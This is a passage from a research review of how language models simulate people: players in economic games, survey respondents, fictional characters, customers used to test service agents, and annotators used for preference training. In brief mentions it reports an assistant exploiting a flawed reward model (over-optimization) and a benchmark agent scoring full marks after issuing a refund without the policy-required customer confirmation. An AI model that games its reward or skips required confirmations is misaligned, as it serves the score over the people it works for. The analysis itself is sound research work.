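
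Shapira and colleagues also reworded the prompts for bargaining and negotiation, for example by describing the player as inexperienced, fair-minded, emotional or selfish. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across the ten usable versions, and 100 of 106 with the selfish persona. A persona might still correct idealization. Every player got the same one, so if "selfish" had made all the predicted players less generous by the right amount, the correlation would hardly have changed.

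### Where post-trained models predict better

The result reversed when there was no history to read. Post-trained models won 57 comparisons to 14 on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries. They also led in the first round of the longer games, though the lead is statistically clear only in bargaining.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what people endorse. The usual training method changes the probability of each response roughly as follows:

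new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / *β*)

The reward reflects what raters approve of, and a smaller *β* lets it change the model more. Suppose a base model gives a 60 per cent chance that a betrayed player forgives and a 40 per cent chance that the player retaliates. If forgiving earns one more unit of reward and *β* is 0.5, the chance of forgiveness rises to 92 per cent. Retaliation then becomes too unlikely, and so does bluffing. This matters most in long games. People have less reason to bluff or retaliate in a single round, so a model that predicts approved behaviour loses little accuracy there.

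The reversal counts against the simplest alternative, that post-training just damages the model, because a damaged model should do worse everywhere. It is weaker evidence that models learn to predict endorsed behaviour, since behaviour can be endorsed as moral or as rational. The researchers describe raters as rewarding cooperative and fair responses, which would lead to moral idealization. But their direct evidence is closer to rational idealization, because it comes from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the one-shot games, predictions correlated 0.41 with the equilibrium for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models, compared with 0.62 for people's actual choices. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which raters would be unlikely to call cooperative.

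*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, a 2026 review of how models and people play strategic games, finds that models are "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging than humans". This finding has the same ambiguity, because if fairness and self-interest both count as normative, almost any departure from human behaviour fits the theory.

The correlations show that post-trained models misjudged which situations lead people to accept or cooperate, but they do not show the direction of the error either. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a better idea of the direction, although its models played the game themselves. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with changing ones. Most of the models either cooperated at a high rate with both or cooperated more when partners changed. These models were too cooperative,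 and they also did not respond to having a fixed partner as people do.

Another possible explanation doesn't involve norms. From the second round on, the prompt contains the player's earlier decisions. A base model, trained only to continue text, may be better at using them to predict, for example, that a player who keeps rejecting offers will reject the next one. A post-trained model may instead give the decision it would make as the player. This would also produce a switch after the first round. Replacing each player's history with another player's would help test this explanation. If it is right, the base models should lose most of their advantage.

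The results of Binz and colleagues fit this explanation. Their prompts included each participant's whole session up to the decision, and base models predicted better than post-trained models in every domain, including economic games and risky choices. So the lottery result reversed again when the prompt included a person's earlier choices. However, the two studies also used different scores, and Binz and colleagues' score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

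The reversal is also less certain than it looks from the win counts. For the one-shot games, the appendix of the Shapira paper lists correlations with human choices between −0.13 and 0.16 for every model. Yet 71 pairs passed a filter that requires at least one correlation of 0.3, which is hard to reconcile with those values. In the lotteries, the result depends on the model family. Post-training raised the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.19 to 0.67, but the base model did better in 12 of the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7 billion parameters. Post-training may mainly help models that previously had trouble understanding the lottery questions.

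### Answering as a person or estimating a population

The models also had to predict the share of people choosing an option in the one-shot games and lotteries, rather than one person's decision as in the repeated games. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) show in *Emulate or Estimate?* that this distinction can matter. They gave three pairs of base and post-trained models 59 questions from a Pew survey about the economy. In one test, the models answered many times in free text as members of a group, such as Republicans or people with high incomes, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's options. In the other, the models directly estimated what percentage of the group would choose each option.

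| Average distance from the human distribution (Wasserstein) | Answering as people | Estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base → post-trained | 0.457 → 0.703 | 0.492 → 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base → post-trained | 0.415 → 0.573 | 0.605 → 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base → post-trained | 0.443 → 0.643 | 0.460 → 0.347 |

Post-training made all three models worse at answering as people, but it made two of them clearly better at estimating what percentage of people hold an opinion. A post-trained model may therefore estimate the distribution of opinions well and still fail to reproduce it when it plays the respondents one by one. A company that only wants to know how many customers hold an opinion could ask a model for the percentage instead of simulating customers.

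Post-training also led models to exaggerate differences between groups, which base models had understated. When base models answered as people, the differences were about 70 per cent as large as in the survey. With post-trained models, they were about twice as large as in the survey. So the exaggerated gap between liberals and conservatives in many silicon samples may come largely from post-training. This is a small study of one topic, and nobody outside the companies can repeat it or the comparison in economic games on the most capable models, because their developers do not release the base versions.

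### People as calculators

The clearest evidence for rational idealization comes from gambling problems. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, used 9,831 choices between two gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. A gamble's expected value is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability, so a 50 per cent chance of $10 has an expected value of $5. A simple rational agent always picks the gamble with the higher expected value.

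The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict what a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the rational choice, while people's real choices correlated only 0.48 with it. The correlation was similar, 0.90, when GPT-4o chose as if it were the participant. Part of the gap is due to the scoring, since the model gave one answer per problem while the human figure was the share of people choosing each gamble, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

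Reasoning had a mixed effect on GPT-4 Turbo's predictions. It raised their correlation with human choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but also raised the average squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. The model became better at predicting which gamble would be more popular, but its estimates of the margin became less accurate. Without reasoning, it sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities, which is also unlike how people choose. Oddly, GPT-4o's answers came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

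A second experiment may explain why such predictions seem plausible. People had ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with theirs, and both were close to the ranking that results from assuming the chooser is rational. People seem to expect others to act more rationally than people actually do, so a simulation that is too rational can still seem lifelike to them.

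Liu and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may fit models to people's expectations rather than their behaviour, because raters may judge a response by what they expect from the model. They did not test base models, though, and they mention that editors remove mistakes from much of the text models learn from. In that case, some of the excess rationality would be present before post-training.

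### Cheerful chats and unconvincing villains

*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* looked for a cause of moral idealization in the training data. Eight models wrote group chats among two to eight characters on a given topic, and a standard program rated their messages as more positive than those in two collections of human chats. The paper also found that the preferred responses in PRISM and UltraFeedback, two preference datasets used to train models, tend to have a more positive tone. Preference training is therefore a plausible source of the models' positive tone, but the paper does not show how much this training changed it.

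Another kind of idealization in the same study probably comes from pretraining. When the models invented characters for the chats, between 27 and 62 per cent were professionals such as engineers and teachers, compared with about 10 per cent of the world's workers. Farm workers and people in elementary jobs make up 40 per cent of the world's workers but at most 6 per cent of the characters. Professionals account for 52 per cent of occupation mentions in a large collection of digitized books, and a base model trained on similar text would presumably learn the same skew.

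Fiction allows a test with people who are supposed to be bad. For the Moral RolePlay benchmark, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, chose 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables* is at the top level and the cruel boy king Joffrey from *Game of Thrones* at the bottom. Each model received a description of the character and a scene, and continued the scene in that role. A language model then listed the inconsistencies with the character's traits and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe):

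score = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of ratings) − 0.1 × (highest rating) + 0.15 × (number of turns)

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the decline occurs between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, often replacing them with plain aggression. This differs from the self-interested equilibrium play in one-shot games. Post-trained models can apparently work out what a selfish player should do but still write a selfish character badly, so the kind of idealization seems to depend on the task.

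The decline is smaller than the study's title suggests. One extra inconsistency of the mildest kind lowers a score by 0.5 or 0.6 points, which is about the whole difference between the scores for paragons and villains. The judge, a language model, may also have been stricter with villains. Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but the benchmark compares post-trained models with one another, and its characters are invented. A novelist's villain is probably easier to recognize, and to portray wrongly, than an ordinary person who is sometimes petty.

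### Simulating people with base models

If post-training causes much of this, an obvious remedy is to use base models, which have not been post-trained. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that a base model contains a mixture of possible speakers, and that a sample of someone's dialogue narrows the mixture to people like them. They had pairs of models write the next message in conversations from Reddit, chatbot logs and other sources. On a measure of how similar two collections of text are, where 1 means indistinguishable, large base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit and two sets of chatbot logs, and their post-trained versions scored substantially lower.

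In a travel-planning task, the simulated traveller had a list of private wishes, such as outdoor seating, and the other person opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The base model replied that it was doing great, much as the human had. The post-trained model immediately asked for places that were safe during Covid and had outdoor seating. Such a simulated user is more cooperative and better organized than a real one, even though the reply isn't especially kind.

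Base models sometimes write replies that don't belong in the conversation, and over a long exchange their replies can drift from what the person wants. Kang and colleagues therefore combine a base model and a post-trained model in a tandem model. The base model writes several candidate replies, and the post-trained model picks one and leaves it unchanged. The tandem model kept nearly all of the base model's resemblance to human text. In conversations about bookings and similar tasks, it also matched the order in which people ask, answer and confirm better than either model did alone.

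Neither approach solves the problem of excess knowledge. Base models were also trained on Wikipedia, and they make many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people do. The resemblance score compares whole collections of messages, so it does not show whether a particular reply fits its speaker. Binz and colleagues found less encouraging evidence on individuals. When they added participants' age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers to the prompt, predictions of the participants' choices hardly changed for either base or post-trained models.

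*OdysSim* (2026) trains base models on a large collection of human behaviour before any assistant training. For a model with 4 billion parameters, this reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts real human text, from 12.00 to 5.28. This result suggests that ordinary web text is not the best preparation for simulating people, even without post-training.

### Profiles made from past behaviour

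A researcher who has to use a post-trained model can still change the information it is given about the players. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built profiles from records of earlier experiments. One model read each participant's record and scored the participant from 0 to 10 on traits from the research literature, quoting the evidence for each score. A second model simulated players with these profiles. The researchers kept the traits that brought the simulations closest to real results, and tested them on new participants playing under new rules.

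They scored each simulation by the distance *D* between the simulated and the human distribution of outcomes:

score = 100 × (*D* of an uninformed guess − *D* of the simulation) / (*D* of an uninformed guess − *D* of a second human sample)

A simulation no better than the guess scores 0, and one as close as another group of people scores 100.

| | Best single trait | All traits | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
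| Public-goods games | 65.5 | 62.5 | −1.0 |
| Three-player bargaining | 77.5 | 53.1 | 40.5 |
| Money-request games | 73.5 | 70.8 | 12.2 |

The best trait in the public-goods games was how sharply a player cuts contributions after others have contributed little or behaved badly. Post-trained models are thought to underestimate this kind of retaliation, and one line about it, with evidence, removed about two thirds of the error. Some of the improvement may come from the evidence rather than the trait score, since a profile could include a player's actual contributions before and after others stopped contributing. General personas did much worse in these games, and the best, taken from the Twin-2K-500 survey, scored 18.6.

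These scores are for groups of new players, so they do not show that a profile can predict what the person it describes will do next. The choice of trait also matters, since in the public-goods games, describing how readily a player makes promises made the simulations less like human behaviour than using no profile. Profiles from one kind of game were also unreliable in another, and sometimes made predictions worse than using no profile.

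## Customers simulated to test service agents

Before a company lets an AI agent handle bookings and refunds, it needs to know how well the agent deals with customers. In tests, a language model called a *user simulator* usually plays the customers. If these simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones, the agent's score will be too high, and the company may not find out until the agent is serving the public.

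Many such tests follow the design of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent can read and change a database of orders or flights, and has to follow a written policy with rules such as exchanging only orders that have already arrived. The simulator has access to neither the database nor the policy. It receives an instruction hidden from the agent, for example that it is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. Mei is in debt, sad and very brief. The simulator then writes Mei's messages until it ends the conversation.

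The instruction allows only one correct outcome, so a program can do the scoring:

reward = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

The first factor is 1 if the final database exactly matches the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent told the customer everything required, such as how much Mei could save. Otherwise, each is 0. The best agent in 2024, GPT-4o, solved 61.2 per cent of the retail tasks and 35.2 per cent of the airline tasks. Agents have improved a lot since then. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, one agent solved 98 per cent of the telephone support tasks, though the simulator still causes some failures in that benchmark.

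### People in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the τ-bench instructions to 451 people in the United States. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, and 31 simulators did the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the human participants. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0 per cent had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's. A word such as "please" or "sorry" appeared in 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3 per cent of people's. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed just "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the participant took eight.

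Simulators also tended to give more information at the start than people did. In a smaller comparison on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43 per cent of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32 per cent for people. An agent that receives all the information at once doesn't have to work out what is missing.

When the agent made a mistake, the simulators were more accommodating than people were. In one airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking, and the human participant answered "Wrong reservation" and later repeated it. GPT-4o apologized, then told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just described as a different trip. Across all tasks, GPT-4o suggested a change of plan in 19.1 per cent of its messages, compared with 8.4 per cent for people.

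Zhou and colleagues also conclude that simulators lack realistic frustration, but their word counts support this less clearly. In the 50-task comparison, emotional words appeared in 1.3 per cent of GPT-5-mini's messages and the same share of people's. The participants had not lost any money, though, and the real complaints in Kuaishou's logs were much angrier.

### The User-Sim Index

To summarize the differences, Zhou and colleagues introduced the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100. Its first four parts cover communication style, how customers give information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. Each part averages several measures, such as the share of polite messages. If *M* is the simulator's value and *H* the human one, the score for one measure is

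Dice = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For GPT-4o's politeness this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

The fifth part, the *calibration error* (ECE), compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, took the absolute difference between the two rates at each level, and averaged these differences, weighting each level by its number of tasks. The sixth part, Eval, measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's.

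USI = [style + information + clarification + reaction + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

| | One group of people against the others | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
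| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| USI | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator. Communication style accounts for about 40 per cent of the gap between it and people, and success rates for only about 4 per cent. Style includes how often messages contain a long dash, which makes little difference when an agent is booking a flight. Like the accuracy score, the index ignores the direction of errors, so only the individual rates can show whether a simulator idealizes people.

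Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

Some simulated users are hard to tell from real ones, though they can still make the agent's job easier than real users would. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), judges always rated real contact-centre conversations as more realistic than gpt-4o-mini's, but rated them as more realistic than Qwen2.5-Instruct's only 59 per cent of the time. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests coding agents, annotators mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46 per cent of comparisons, close to chance.

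### Inflated scores and ratings

The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones. Most general-purpose simulators gave a higher success rate than people did, though the gap varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error was 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people, although its USI was only 60.3. So a simulator can behave quite unlike people and still give roughly the right success rates.

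The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following their assigned role. For example, UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

Benchmarks also use models to judge how well an agent served the customer, a task closely related to labelling preferences for training. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than participants did on a three-point scale (no, partially, yes). Its rating for willingness to use the agent again was 0.83 points higher than theirs on a five-point scale. But it rated task completion slightly lower than they did.

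The automatic reward did not match people's judgement either. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that received a reward of 0. Some may have been satisfied with an outcome the benchmark didn't allow for, or may not have noticed that the agent had changed the wrong thing.

### Why hard tasks do not fit

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers do not make agents look too good on every kind of task. They first ran all 115 retail tasks with four simulators and the same agent, GPT-4o. The agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. A company that changed its simulator between two tests could mistake that nine-point difference for an improvement in its agent.

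The researchers then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks that the agent had solved 60 per cent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0 per cent of the time with Americans. But on the hardest tasks, which it had never solved with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time.

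Part of this underrating probably comes from how the researchers defined difficulty. They counted a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, so the simulated success rate was zero by definition and results with people could only be equal or better. A task that the agent really solves 31 per cent of the time would fail five times in a row in about 16 per cent of cases, so some tasks may be in the hardest group by chance. Rerunning the simulations and comparing the new results with those from people would show how much of the difference remains. The overrating at the 60 per cent level is harder to explain this way, because 60 per cent is close to the agent's average on all retail tasks.

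Mistakes by the simulator could also make hard tasks look impossible, because even a perfect agent will fail if the simulator makes the same mistake every time. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) had annotators check simulated conversations. The annotators found simulator errors in 40 per cent of the retail conversations and 47 per cent of the airline ones. In 12 and 13 per cent respectively, the error made the task impossible to complete, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted the instruction.

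A simulated customer can thus be too helpful in manner and too unreliable about the facts. Its helpfulness raises the agent's score and its unreliability lowers it, so the average score may look right even when both faults are present.

### Customers the simulator represents badly

The simulator was a worse stand-in for some groups than for others. On the tasks done by participants aged 18 to 34, the agent's success rate with simulated customers was 50 per cent.

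| Participants | Calibration error, in percentage points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Across all ages, the success rate was 50.6 per cent for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average for Standard American English speakers was therefore not inflated, although the errors at particular levels of difficulty were large. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent respectively, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

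The gap in the United States remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for education and experience with AI. The speakers of the standard dialect they recruited were all white and the speakers of the other dialect were all Black, so the comparison can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. A company that relied on the simulated score would overestimate how well its agent serves the second group.

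The human participants were also playing assigned customers, so their results may not match those of real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed human conversations and 45 failed simulated ones, and blamed the customer alone in 62.2 per cent of the human conversations and 40.0 per cent of the simulated ones. The human participants misunderstood the task or carried out only part of it. Real customers may be easier to serve in this respect, since someone returning their own water bottle is less likely to forget what they came for. But they may also be harder to serve in other ways, because nobody gives them a clear description of their problem.

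For the same reason, both studies compare groups. No participant had a simulation built to resemble them, so the results can't show whether a model would idealize a particular customer. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) comes closer by pairing each real user with a simulated counterpart and checking whether their conversations fail in the same way.

### Making the customers more difficult

The obvious remedy is to tell the simulator to be less helpful. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) instructs its simulator to reveal information gradually and to wait until the agent asks. Zhou and colleagues tried a broader prompt on GPT-5-mini, asking it to vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human 11 per cent. But uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for people, and the USI fell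 from 70.9 to 64.6.

In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, limiting politeness alone also had mixed effects. It lowered the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Giving the simulator a local name and city reduced the error for India by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenya by 8.6.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built difficult behaviour into the system around the model. The simulated customers ask for services that don't exist, wander off the subject, lose patience, or send very short or unfinished messages. A separate component keeps track of what the customer has said, so that the agent still gets everything it needs. Customers who wandered off the subject lowered success the most, by 29.1 per cent on average. Impatient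 customers made agents apologize more, which used up their limited steps.

These customers are useful for finding weaknesses in service agents, but they aren't necessarily realistic. Once an impatient customer becomes angry, every later message is cynical, which sounds more like a caricature than a typical customer. Nine annotators preferred these conversations to ones from a simpler prompt about 70 per cent of the time. However, Shim and colleagues did not compare the simulated customers with real ones or measure how common each behaviour is.

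A third approach trains the simulator itself. *MIMESIS* (2026) rewards a model for producing 13 behaviours based on patterns in real conversations, such as gradually changing the requirements or not answering a clarifying question. The reward also depends on whether the behaviour comes at a natural point in the conversation.

### Agents trained and tested on easy customers

Companies also train agents with simulated users, and the agents can learn to rely on those users' cooperation. Shim and colleagues trained a small model only on conversations with cooperative customers. It completed 91.6 per cent of tasks for cooperative customers, but only 61.2 per cent for customers who also asked for unavailable services. Adding difficult customers to the training raised the rate for the latter group to 85.7 per cent without lowering it for cooperative customers.

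Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant against different simulators, then had 283 people use them for writing tasks. Training against a model told to play a user raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained version only 51 per cent of the time. When the simulator had been trained on messages from real users, people preferred the resulting assistant 58 per cent of the time.

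A larger simulator significantly improved the assistant on a separate benchmark when it was trained on real users' messages, but not when it was a role-playing model. UserLM-8B was also trained on real users' messages, yet it did badly when assigned the role of a τ-bench customer. A simulator that is good for training an assistant in open conversation may therefore be poor for testing a service agent.

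None of these studies tested safety, but the same problem would affect a safety test. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can get full marks after issuing a refund without the customer confirmation that the policy requires. A simulated customer who accepts whatever the agent does is unlikely to expose this. A safety test with such customers can still reveal dangerous behaviour, but a good result is weak evidence of how the agent will treat people who are confused, angry or vague. Failures also need checking, because the simulator may have caused them.

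It is also unclear whether simulated customers lead companies to choose the wrong agent. If they raise every agent's score by the same amount, the ranking will still be correct. Neither study with human customers can answer this question, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

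## Simulated annotators for training on human preferences

AI assistants learn partly from people's judgements of their answers, but researchers often have a language model supply these judgements instead. If the simulated annotators are nicer, better informed or more consistent than real ones, the assistant learns to satisfy preferences that differ from those of real people.

### How a model learns from choices

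An annotator usually sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. A *reward model* learns from many such choices to give any answer a score, and developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, describe the common way to link scores to choices, the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(*r*A) / [exp(*r*A) + exp(*r*B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))]

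Here *r*A and *r*B are the scores, or utilities, of the two answers. Only the difference between them matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of 1 gives the better answer 73 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize

Σ log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) points out that the standard method pools the choices of all annotators and assumes that they share the same preferences.

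### Why more labels do not remove a bias

Suppose a person finds polite answers padded and prefers blunt ones. For this person, the utility of a polite answer minus that of a blunt one is −1. The default of the model simulating this person strongly favors politeness, with a difference of +2, and the simulation ends up halfway between the two, at +0.5.

| Source of the choices | Utility difference | Picks the polite answer |
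|---|---|---|
| The person | −1 | 27% |
| The person, with a quarter of choices flipped at random | −0.47 (as it appears to the reward model) | 38% |
| Simulation halfway to a neutral default of 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Simulation halfway to a polite default of +2 | +0.5 | 62% |

Random flips and a neutral default both weaken the person's preference for blunt answers but don't reverse it. Only the polite default reverses it, and moving the simulation just over a third of the way towards that default would be enough.

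Collecting more labels makes this problem worse in one respect. With 100 simulated choices, the share of polite picks will usually fall between 53 and 72 per cent. With 10,000, that range narrows to between 61 and 63 per cent, so the reward model is trained on a more precise estimate of the wrong share.

Pooling several people's choices does not remove the error either. If a second person has a preference of +1 for polite answers, the two real people together pick them half the time. Their simulations, at +0.5 and +1.5, pick them 72 per cent of the time. The simulated pair are more alike than the real pair (flattening), and each favours polite answers more than the real person does (moral idealization). An assistant trained on the simulated choices would become more polite than these two people want.

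### AlpacaFarm and the annotator that was too consistent

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of simulated annotators. Its models are long out of date, but it shows that removing noise can also mislead. It aimed to provide a cheap way to try out training methods before paying people. OpenAI models compared pairs of answers written by a small open model, at about $6 per 1,000 comparisons, a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost.

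The simplest simulated annotator was GPT-4 with a single prompt. It agreed with human annotators 65 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (66 per cent). A more elaborate version used 13 annotators, built from different models, prompts and examples, and then flipped a quarter of their choices at random. The 13 were meant to reproduce how much human annotators disagree with each other and with themselves, and none represented a particular person.

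The difference mattered for *over-optimization*, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. This happens because a reward model only estimates what annotators like, and an assistant trained hard enough will find answers that the reward model scores too highly. Dubois and colleagues measured quality by how often annotators preferred the trained model's answers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. With human annotators, quality rose and then fell as training continued. The 13 noisy annotators reproduced this rise and fall, but the single GPT-4 annotator did not.

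A researcher who relied only on GPT-4 would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. GPT-4's choices also made generating 1,024 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one look much better than reinforcement learning, but the human results were very different.

Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, with more mistakes for the assistant to exploit. They measured inconsistency as the average error of one label against the majority of three others. It was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy annotators and 0.1 for GPT-4. Flipping labels at random, without varying the annotators, also seemed to bring back some over-optimization, which supports the explanation. Simulated annotators that are too consistent can therefore hide a failure that would appear with real people, even if they agree with people as often as another person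 would.

Adding noise would not expose every failure, though. In each comparison, the annotators who measured quality had the same underlying preferences as those who supplied the training labels. If simulated annotators like politeness too much, they will approve of an assistant that has become too polite, and its measured quality will not fall. Human and simulated annotators both favoured longer answers, for example, and picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters.

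Training on the realistic, noisy annotators' choices also produced a worse model. Before training on preferences, the model beat Davinci003 in 44 per cent of human comparisons. Reinforcement learning raised this to 55 per cent with human choices and 50 per cent with GPT-4's, but the result with the noisy annotators' choices was 43 per cent. A developer who wants a good assistant may therefore prefer consistent annotators, while one who wants to predict the results of training on human choices needs noisy ones.

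The noisy simulation ranked models and training methods much as people did, with a correlation of 0.98. Its individual scores were less reliable, since it rated GPT-4 and ChatGPT about nine points higher than people did.

### Preferences of people who do not exist

More recent work gives each simulated annotator a persona, often to build a *personalized reward model*, which predicts what one user wants instead of what most people want. Many of these personas aren't based on real people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) defines 84 simulated users by two traits each, such as a preference for long and formal answers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses eight existing reward models as raters in one test. Researchers can use such data to test whether a method learns differences between users at all. But a user who cares only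 about length and formality is a deliberate caricature, and eight reward models may not differ from each other in the ways people do.

Singh and colleagues generated more than a million choices by synthetic users and trained a model to infer a user's tastes from a few examples. They found that the data had to be diverse and each user's choices had to be coherent. When a persona was too vague to imply a clear preference, they refined it until it did. This makes tastes easier to learn but leaves out people who are undecided or contradict themselves. The synthetic users are therefore too consistent, as the single GPT-4 annotator was.

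The method still transferred to real people. Its answers beat those of an unpersonalized model 87 per cent of the time with synthetic users and 70 per cent with human participants. The two figures come from different tasks and different judges, so the 17-point gap only roughly indicates how much better the method works with synthetic users than with real people.

### Checks against the same people's choices

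A stricter test is to predict the choices a particular person made. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, did this for 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots, and 723 participants in the PRISM preference dataset. They gave Llama 3.3 70B different information about each user and asked it which of two answers that user had preferred.

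| Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographic traits | – | 53.9% |
| Persona inferred from past choices | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples of past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. The scores are low partly because Ryan and colleagues removed the easy cases by keeping only pairs on which five model judges disagreed. Neither demographic traits nor a written persona helped this model. Examples of the person's own choices did, but the gain is clear only for PRISM because the margin of error for Chatbot Arena is about four points. Turning choices into a description may lose useful information, or the model may infer too much from the description.

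In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries back two years later. Each participant talked to four versions of the open model Llama without knowing which was which, then ranked them. One was the ordinary model, and another had a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers trained a third on the pooled choices of PRISM participants, and trained a fourth to also adapt to each individual.

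GPT-4o then stood in for each participant, using the person's demographic traits, values and own account of how an AI should behave. In one condition it ranked the four conversations the participant had really had. In the other it held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those. The researchers scored each ranking with Kendall's *τ*, which for four models is

*τ* = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / 6

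| Source of the ranking | Picked the person's favourite | Average *τ* |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
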